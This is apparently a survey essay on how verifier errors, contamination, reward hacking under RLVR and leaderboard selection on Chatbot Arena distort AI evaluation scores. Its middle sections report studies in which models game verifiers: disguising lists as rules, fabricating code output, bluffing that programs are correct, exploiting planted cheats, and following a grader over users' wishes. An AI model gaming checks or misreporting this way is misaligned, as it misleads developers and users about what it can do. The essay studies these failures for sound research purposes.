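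*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that all of these verifiers make mistakes. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key says "1/2". In one audit, four setups of widely used math verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers that were all mathematically identical to the key. Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover every input. Language models used as verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

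Both kinds of error affect the score:

measured score = accuracy × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers (its false negative rate) and accepted 0% of wrong ones (its false positive rate), while a language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If those rates held for a model that solves 40% of the problems, it would score 36% with the first verifier and 54% with the second. Two task scores are therefore comparable only if the same verifier produced both.

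### An answer key exposes a bad proxy

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to maximize a weighted sum of the number of case citations, legal terms and words in its response. This reward was deliberately superficial and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They checked its effect with an answer key, which is unaffected by how a response sounds.

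They then tested the policy on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy, answered questions only | 55.6% | 65.7% |

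The proxy reward climbed steadily during training, from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy fell by 43 points. A developer with the answer key would have noticed the fall early, because accuracy on a smaller test set dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

The drop is much weaker evidence about what happened to the model's legal ability. Nearly all of it came from missing answers. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many answers may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't distinguish this from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. After training, the policy answered only about 35 questions, too few to show whether its accuracy on those had changed. Its accuracy was also at chance before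 training, so it had little measurable ability to lose.

The same responses could have produced a large drop in the average score or a barely visible one, depending on how missing answers were scored. If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the average would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.03.

This training run shows that checking answers against a key can reveal a flawed proxy reward even as the model's output looks increasingly professional. It was a single run with a handwritten reward, so it doesn't show how often learned reward models fail this way.

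### Better formatting and remembered answers

Even if a developer never trains on a benchmark, a model's score on it can rise for reasons other than ability, the simplest of which is formatting. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems but puts only 70% of its answers where the extraction program looks. If formatting and correctness are unrelated, it scores 42%. Training that raises the share of extractable answers from 70% to 95% lifts the score to 57%, although the model solves no more problems.

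Evaluation code often has fallback rules for such cases, which also affect the score. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much of the gain on unfamiliar subjects comes from answer format, describes one in the code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the answer key is a letter from A to E and the extracted answer isn't, the code looks for a letter elsewhere in the text. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

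Contamination is harder to rule out because pretraining uses huge amounts of web text, which may include benchmark problems and their solutions. Even if a developer holds a benchmark out of RLHF, the model may already have been trained on it in pretraining. A model that can solve half of all new problems but has memorized the answers to 30% of the test will score 65% instead of 50%.

Memorized answers mainly inflate the model's score before RLHF. They can also inflate the gain from training if training makes the model better at recalling them. A dispute about random rewards centers on this possibility.

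### Random rewards that raised math scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. Judged by the scores alone, the random reward would seem nearly as good as an answer key.

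Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics contest.

One explanation is clipping, a standard limit on how far a single update can change the probability of a token. Random rewards push the model in random directions, and these pushes should roughly cancel out. Clipping can keep them from canceling and strengthen behavior that is already common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style resembling computer code, and on this explanation, clipping made that helpful style more frequent.

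*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The study also suggests that mismatched prompt formatting lowered the base model's starting score, and that some of the apparent gain was only recovery from this.

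*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own training data were clean, because none of its datasets are among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This reply is fairly weak, since it relies on a published list and concerns the training problems, while the evidence of memorization concerns the test. Gupta and Joshi's survey raises a better objection, that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. On that view, the gains depend on how strong the model already is, and the bias from clipping is too small to explain them.

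*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also suggests that memorization isn't necessary. It trained models with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The proposed explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behavior the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

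Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. But all of these explanations trace the gain to a skill or a memory the model had before training. A random reward can't teach a model which answers are right. A developer therefore needs to know how much a random reward would have raised the score before crediting the actual reward with the gain.

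### Narrow tests and SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also credit wrong answers because its tests check too little. HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, originally had only a few tests per problem. When researchers increased the number of tests about 80-fold, scores fell by up to 19–29%.

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and a fix counts if it passes a set of tests. An audit by Rajan (2026) found that the tests for up to 28.5% of the sampled tasks accepted at least one patch known to be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Rajan also compared 134 public submissions and found inflated pass rates on tasks with this weakness. The comparison is observational, so it can't show whether developers had trained their models to exploit weak tests.

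OpenAI said in February 2026 that the SWE-bench Verified benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a small difference between two strong models could reflect memory or luck with faulty tests. Even sound tests leave out much of what matters in software, so a maintainer might not merge code that passes them.

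### When the verifier supplies the reward

Many developers now train models directly on task scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a response earns 1 point if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not, without a learned reward model. The score on the training problems is then no longer a held-out measure, and training can reinforce any mistake the verifier makes.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to the same problem and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose that out of eight responses, two are right, one is wrong but accepted, and five are wrong and rejected. If accepted responses earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.375. Each accepted response scores 0.625 above that average, so training reinforces the wrong one as strongly as the two right ones.

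As in Gans's example, training to the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. Suppose the model starts with 20% right answers, 5% wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and 75% wrong answers that it rejects.

| Penalty weight β | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Task score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
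| Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 71% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 98% | 91% |

Training is worthwhile in this example because accuracy rises a lot. But the score overstates accuracy by 5 points at the start and 20 at the end. The verifier never changes, yet its false positive rate climbs from 6% to 91% because nearly all the wrong answers left after training are ones it accepts. A developer who tested the verifier only before training would badly underestimate the problem.

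The developer can't find these errors in the reward logs either, since every accepted answer earns 1 point, whether it is right or wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting them.

### Why some errors grow and others fade

In the table, one in five accepted responses is wrong at every stage. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this kind of training as a filter that removes rejected responses but leaves the mix of accepted ones unchanged. Some researchers have found that a trained model's accepted errors are the ones it made before training, but others have found that training makes such errors much more common.

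Actual training moves in small steps and may not reach the filter's result. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of two accepted answers to one problem, and V is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, then without any influence from other problems:

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) ∝ (p₁ − p₂)(1 − V)

Training therefore increases the more common answer's lead. If the model gives an accepted wrong answer to a hard problem 5% of the time and the right answer 1% of the time, training favors the wrong answer.

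A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem also affects its answers to others. When the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer on a problem, the model becomes more likely to give that kind of answer, and when the verifier rejects it, the model becomes less likely to. A trick that works on every problem should therefore become more common, while an error that happens to pass on one problem should become rarer.

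Li and colleagues tested this with a very small model and 64 multiplication problems. The verifier also accepted one chosen wrong answer per problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted responses were wrong. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%.

When a single error worked on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% across ten runs, but individual runs ended between 2% and 56%, and the median of 11% was below the starting level. With larger training steps, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. An error was consistently more persistent when it worked across problems, but the training settings determined whether the share grew.

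Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran a similar test on larger models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, training them to add and subtract decimals. The verifier was correct except that it accepted any response containing a certain word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with an error-free verifier, leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

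A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, but once nearly every response contains the word, all responses earn the same reward and learning stops. To use the word "python", however, the models wrote code they could not run and made up its output. In one case, the made-up result was −33.054 for a sum that comes to 79.637.

An error thus does the most damage when the model already makes it fairly often and it goes along with worse answers. The initial false positive rate measures neither. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. When Egashira and colleagues accepted only answers on one side of it, the initial false positive rate fell, but final accuracy was worse than with the full range, probably because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

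### Lists in place of rules

The researchers planted the errors in these experiments, whereas *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a weakness that arises from how a task checks its answers. The model sees descriptions of trains and must find a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the proposed rule labels the given trains correctly, so a list that names each eastbound train passes even though it contains no rule.

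To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same response again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never used such lists, but the GPT-5 family and Olmo3, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained with RLVR, used them repeatedly. Across all the models, 40 lists appeared in the easier half of the tasks and 458 in the harder half. For GPT-5-mini, the number rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high.

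Some responses presented the list as a rule, for instance by defining an eastbound train as one that has this car, or that car, and so on through the list. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training also rewards concealment. A simpler explanation is that the task requires a rule, and this is the easiest way to write a list as one.

The models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so this comparison can't show what caused the behavior. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier. With the usual verifier, a gap between the ordinary score and the score after renaming opened midway through training and kept growing. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the weaker verifier caused the behavior, though only for one kind of puzzle.

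### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang ran a comparable experiment on programming and got a much more reassuring result. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version called MBPP+ has about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems in two otherwise identical setups, using the original tests as the reward in one and the extra tests in the other. Each setup had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, including a margin of 1.5 points for what would count as real harm.

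Training on the original tests instead of the extra tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected ability. Zhang scored all the models with the extra tests on 292 new problems, and those trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse (90% interval from 0.42 better to 0.74 worse).

Accepting wrong programs also didn't lead the model to write more of them. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. The share didn't grow in two models from other families either, even in runs twice as long, though for one of them the test could have missed a moderate increase.

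Some of these programs were correct but failed because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in the main experiment and confirmed errors in 47.6% of them. Earlier versions of the audit put the share at 68.8% and 59.9%, but Zhang then found more cases in which the tests were wrong.

The experiment used small models and short problems, and both versions gained only two to three points on new MBPP problems, which left little room for a difference between them. It can't rule out worse effects in larger models or on longer tasks.

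The contrast with the train puzzles probably arises because one trick, listing the trains, passes every puzzle, so training keeps rewarding the same behavior. A faulty Python function, however, typically passes because three tests happened to miss its particular bug, and that bug doesn't help on the next problem. Li and colleagues propose this kind of difference as a reason earlier studies disagree, but nobody seems to have tested it directly on large models.

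### Paying for a verdict that no test can confirm

Some rewards are exploitable because only one of two answers can be checked. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. If it reports a bug, it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No finite set of tests can prove that a function is correct, so the model receives a fixed reward for saying the function is correct, whether or not it is.

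Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the chance that the model's example really exposes the bug. On a faulty program, an honest report earns p × r on average, while calling the program correct always earns b. Honesty pays better only if

p × r / b > 1

One of their models found a working example 73.5% of the time. With r = 1, bluffing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the reward for "correct" is above 0.735.

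The experiments largely confirmed this threshold. Most runs that started below it ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, while no run that started above it did. Some runs that started just below it recovered because the model got better at finding bugs during training. Raising the reward for bugs to three times the threshold caused a different problem, with two models calling about half of the correct programs faulty.

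### Counting exploits and testing for a motive

Task scores don't show how often a model cheated to get its points. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to count this directly. The researchers gave models text-based games and a simulated file system containing planted opportunities to cheat. Depending on the game, a model could open a file with the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, or read or edit its opponent's instructions. Because the researchers had planted these opportunities, a program could detect when a model used them, without a human or AI judge.

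The benchmark covers 21 games, and each run consists of three games in a row. On average, the 12 models used a planted exploit in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments with five of the models, they generally cheated more in harder games, and an explicit ban reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it. In a word game with a hidden solution file, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again in later games.

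These rates depend heavily on what the researchers planted. On average, models exploited code bugs in 34.8% of runs but edited the opponent's instructions in 3.8%. The count includes any model that opens the solution file, even one that was just exploring, and misses exploits the researchers didn't anticipate.

A count of exploits also doesn't show whether a model has learned a few separate tricks or a general tendency to satisfy whatever grades it. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader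 rewarded.

If this happens more widely, a high task score could partly reflect a habit of working out what the grader rewards, which helps users only when they want the same thing. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the researchers had to create the conflict by teaching the models new beliefs.

A task score can also understate ability, because a model may put less effort into some tasks than into others.

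### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

No verifier is perfect, yet RLVR has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Part of the reason is that random errors mostly cancel out. If a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, the average reward is

false positive rate + J × (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves a correct signal at 70% of full strength.

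*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that training with a positive J mostly just takes longer, whereas more computing power won't help if J is zero or less. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reward errors.

This result depends on several conditions, most importantly that the policy can't learn to trigger the errors. The verifier that accepted any response with the word "python" started with few false positives, but training made them common. Errors that are always the same can also be harmless, as in Zhang's experiment, as long as no single behavior exploits many of them.

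Training must also run long enough to make up for the weaker signal, and a KL penalty can lower final accuracy no matter how long training runs. False positives tend to do more harm than false negatives. At a J of 0.3, models trained to write code reached 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% when there were no errors.

The model matters as well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level (J = 0.4). Most of the reassuring evidence comes from the Qwen family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

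## What happens when a held-out measure is used to choose models

A developer can inflate a model's score on a held-out measure without training on it, by testing many versions of the model and releasing the one that scores best. The score is inflated because part of that version's lead is usually due to luck.

### The best of many equal versions

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions of a model and measures the Arena rating of each with a standard error of 5 points, which takes about 4,800 votes per version against an evenly matched opponent. By chance, some versions will score too high and others too low. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will appear about 10 points better than it is.

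For k equally good versions measured with a standard error of s,

expected inflation = s × m(k)

where m(k) is the average value of the highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 log k).

| Versions tested | m(k) | Inflation with 1,000 votes each (s = 11) | Inflation with 4,800 votes each (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
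| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

Going from one version to ten adds more inflation than going from ten to fifty. Quadrupling the votes halves it.

Model versions usually differ in quality, so the version with the highest measured rating tends to be better than average, though part of its lead is measurement error. Suppose the true ratings and the measurement errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and s. The winner among k versions then appears to beat the average version by m(k) × √(τ² + s²), where m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, and the share τ²/(τ² + s²) of that lead is real. With 27 versions and τ = s = 5, the winner appears 14 points better than average and is really 7 points better.

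Task scores have the same problem. A model that solves 60% of a 500-problem benchmark has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the best of 27 equally good versions could score up to 4.4 points too high. With only 30 problems, that inflation could reach 18 points. It is usually smaller because all the versions answer the same problems, so an unusually easy set raises every score without favoring any version.

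### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this kind of selection on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, by combining several sets of records that covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models. The paper discloses that most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that visitors rarely saw one of Cohere's models.

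"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google in anonymous testing on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4, and it had another 16 models on the site's leaderboard for image understanding. No academic lab had a private model in testing. A developer could see the results for all its versions and release only the best one, while the other scores were never made public.

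Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who always reported the better of two identical copies would still benefit from that noise. If the published margins are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the developer would gain about 6 points on average.

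The size of the effect with many versions is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives conflicting figures. In one place the gain is about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another it is about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. Some of the simulated gain is also real rather than inflated, because it comes from finding a better version.

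Arena estimates that scores are inflated by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 equal versions with 3,000 votes each, so Arena's figure looks reasonable. An 11-point inflation is still enough to change the order of closely ranked models. Singh and colleagues didn't have the private scores of Meta's or Google's versions, so they couldn't measure how much either company gained.

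### Who receives the prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt visitors send to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' comparisons. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of private versions they were testing from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

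"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small startup, exceeded 3.3%.

Arena said that open models had received 40.9% of comparisons and that the study undercounted them. Much of this dispute seems to be about which models count as open. The figure Arena objected to, about 9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the study's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

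Visitors often repeat earlier prompts, which makes the data more valuable. Removing duplicates from about 197,000 short conversations eliminated 20% of the prompts in an average month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. A developer with plenty of recent data can therefore see part of the next month's test in advance.

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. For each ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o chose between the model's answer and one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

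| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. But a model can become more useful in conversation without learning more facts, so the MMLU scores can't show whether the improvement was real. A set of conversations from outside Arena would have been a better check.

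Arena's main objection is that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues anticipated this and cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings. That correlation doesn't guarantee that the rankings will agree about a model trained on Arena data, for the same reason that AutoEval could fail on a model optimized to score well on it.

### Arena's rules since the study

Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is a legitimate purpose for a benchmark.

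In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rule it adopted on September 18, 2025 applies to any model that was tested anonymously and then released, but the model keeps its "preliminary" tag until it receives "enough" fresh votes, rather than a stated number.

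If the site keeps the old votes, fresh votes reduce the inflation only gradually. Suppose a winning version's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 votes would reduce the inflation to 5 points, but reducing it to 1 point would take 27,000 new votes in total. Discarding the votes that led to the selection would remove the inflation at once. Arena can recalculate scores this way, as it did in July 2026 when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast since July 1, without giving a reason.

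The table compares the study's five main recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer sees the results of an unreleased version, and it can withdraw the version during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers can test multiple versions, with no stated maximum |
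| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such quota |
| Show models in the way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list records all models retired from anonymous comparisons |

The sampling rule has changed since the study, but according to LMArena's policy (2025), models with higher or more uncertain scores were still more likely to appear in September 2025.

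The list of retired models addresses the problem of models being retired without notice. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort the rankings because a retired model's rating reflects the prompts of its time, and the mix of prompts changes. The share in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, the prompts shifted from mostly one kind of task to mostly another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because that model's results came mainly from the first kind of task.

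### The Llama 4 version that Meta didn't release

A rating can also mislead when it belongs to a different model from the one released. In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 with a high Arena score for a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but the model people could download was a different version.

The site's operators said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of their policy didn't match what they expected from developers (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, began testing the downloadable version and promised to update their rules.

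More votes on the experimental version would have measured its popularity more precisely, but readers would still have attributed the result to the model they could download.

Arena now requires developers who want a leaderboard score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model.

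### Rigged votes and fragile rankings

People can also manipulate the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of this risk. One, by Min and colleagues, found that a few hundred added votes could change the top of the leaderboard. The other found that attackers can work out which model wrote an anonymous answer and then consistently vote for or against that model.

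Hiding the models' names until after the vote offers only partial protection against manipulation. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it began applying its other filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal the model's identity. Arena reported that the January changes barely affected the rankings. This could mean that few bad votes had been counted, or that the filters missed attackers who vote much like everyone else.

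Rankings can be fragile even if every vote is honest. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. The recalculation is exact, so every change they report is real, but the method can miss other sets of votes that would also change the top model.

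Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case because they chose which votes to remove, and losing two random votes would rarely matter. It shows that the top two models were practically tied, although a ranked list puts one above the other. A developer who chooses between two versions on such a small margin is relying almost entirely on luck.

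Rankings on MT-bench, a smaller test in which experts judge answers to carefully written prompts, were noticeably more robust. Huang and colleagues think the experts and prompts are the likely reason. They also found that rankings are less robust when the ratings are close together, so larger gaps between the models on MT-bench could explain part of the difference. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less robust than those based on AI judges.

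### Who runs Arena and who pays for it

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley and is now a company. It changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. It makes money by selling AI developers and other businesses evaluations based on visitors' feedback.

The paid service started in September 2025. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in funding at a $1.7 billion valuation and said that OpenAI, Google and xAI were using its evaluations to improve their models. In October it raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that the company was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year in June.

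Arena sells services to the industry whose products it ranks. When it introduced its paid service, the company promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method, regardless of commercial interests. Outsiders can partly check this because the company publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data.

Even if Arena keeps that promise, its paid service gives developers details of what voters like and samples of their feedback. Arena also shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve. Both practices may well improve products, but they make the public rating less of a held-out measure. Arena offers flexible prices to nonprofit institutions and supports open-weight models, which could reduce the advantage of wealthy developers.

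Arena has also changed what it measures. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from some conversations that began as ordinary chats with a single model. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena adjusts the ratings for both biases. In June, it added a leaderboard for AI agents that also uses signals from real sessions, such as how often users have to correct the agent. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims of having finished a task.

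### Reusing a test without fitting its accidents

Repeated testing does more damage when a developer uses each result to decide what to try next. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes to a model, none of which affects its ability. On one fixed set of problems, each change raises or lowers the score by chance, typically by about 1 point. The best single change appears to help by 1.9 points. If the developer keeps every change that seemed to help and the effects add up, the model appears to gain 8 points, but its expected gain on new problems is zero.

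*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a remedy in which developers can query the held-out data only through a program.

1. The developer asks how well a model performs.
2. The program calculates the result on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data.
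4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget runs out, the developer needs fresh data.

The noise makes it hard to tell which changes happened to suit the held-out data. If each result in the developer's example had about 3 points of noise, keeping every change that seemed to help would produce a false gain of about 2.5 points instead of 8. But the developer could no longer reliably detect a real improvement of a point or two from a single result.

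This could work for a private benchmark if one team guards the problems and another develops the model. It can't protect a benchmark whose problems and answers are public, because nobody can limit how often developers run it. If the benchmark is small, developers also can't query it many times before the noise hides any useful result.

Fresh data is the most practical part of the remedy on Arena because people vote there every day. After choosing among 27 versions with 4,800 votes each, a developer could collect another 4,800 votes on the winner and report only the score from those new votes. This would add less than 4% to the total number of votes and remove the inflation caused by selecting the winner.

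Limits and noise would be harder to apply. Arena could cap the number of private versions and round the scores it gives developers, but developers can learn much more from the conversations it shares than from a score. They could have their own raters or a reward model judge those conversations. Some prompts also repeat, so next month's test isn't entirely new.

No part of the remedy can correct a bias that voters share, such as a taste for flattery, because the remedy removes only the chance errors of a particular sample.

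## Where human preference and task scores disagree

New votes can't reveal a bias that all voters share, but comparing the votes with task scores sometimes can. Researchers who measured both on the same models have found some that did better with raters than on tasks and others that did the reverse, and the raters were not always wrong when the two measures disagreed.

### Two early cases

In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size that was not trained on human feedback. But RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced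 the losses, but didn't eliminate them, and labelers liked the responses just as much.

The two measures also disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to them nearly 80% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Neither measure was wrong, because the public tests covered a different mix of tasks from the customer requests that labelers judged.

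*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gives a clearer case of raters being misled. The researchers trained small models to imitate ChatGPT's answers, without RLHF. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On targeted tests, however, the training had closed little or none of their gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its knowledge.

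### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

A developer often has to choose a reward model before training a policy with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference data or tasks with known answers are the better guide to that choice.

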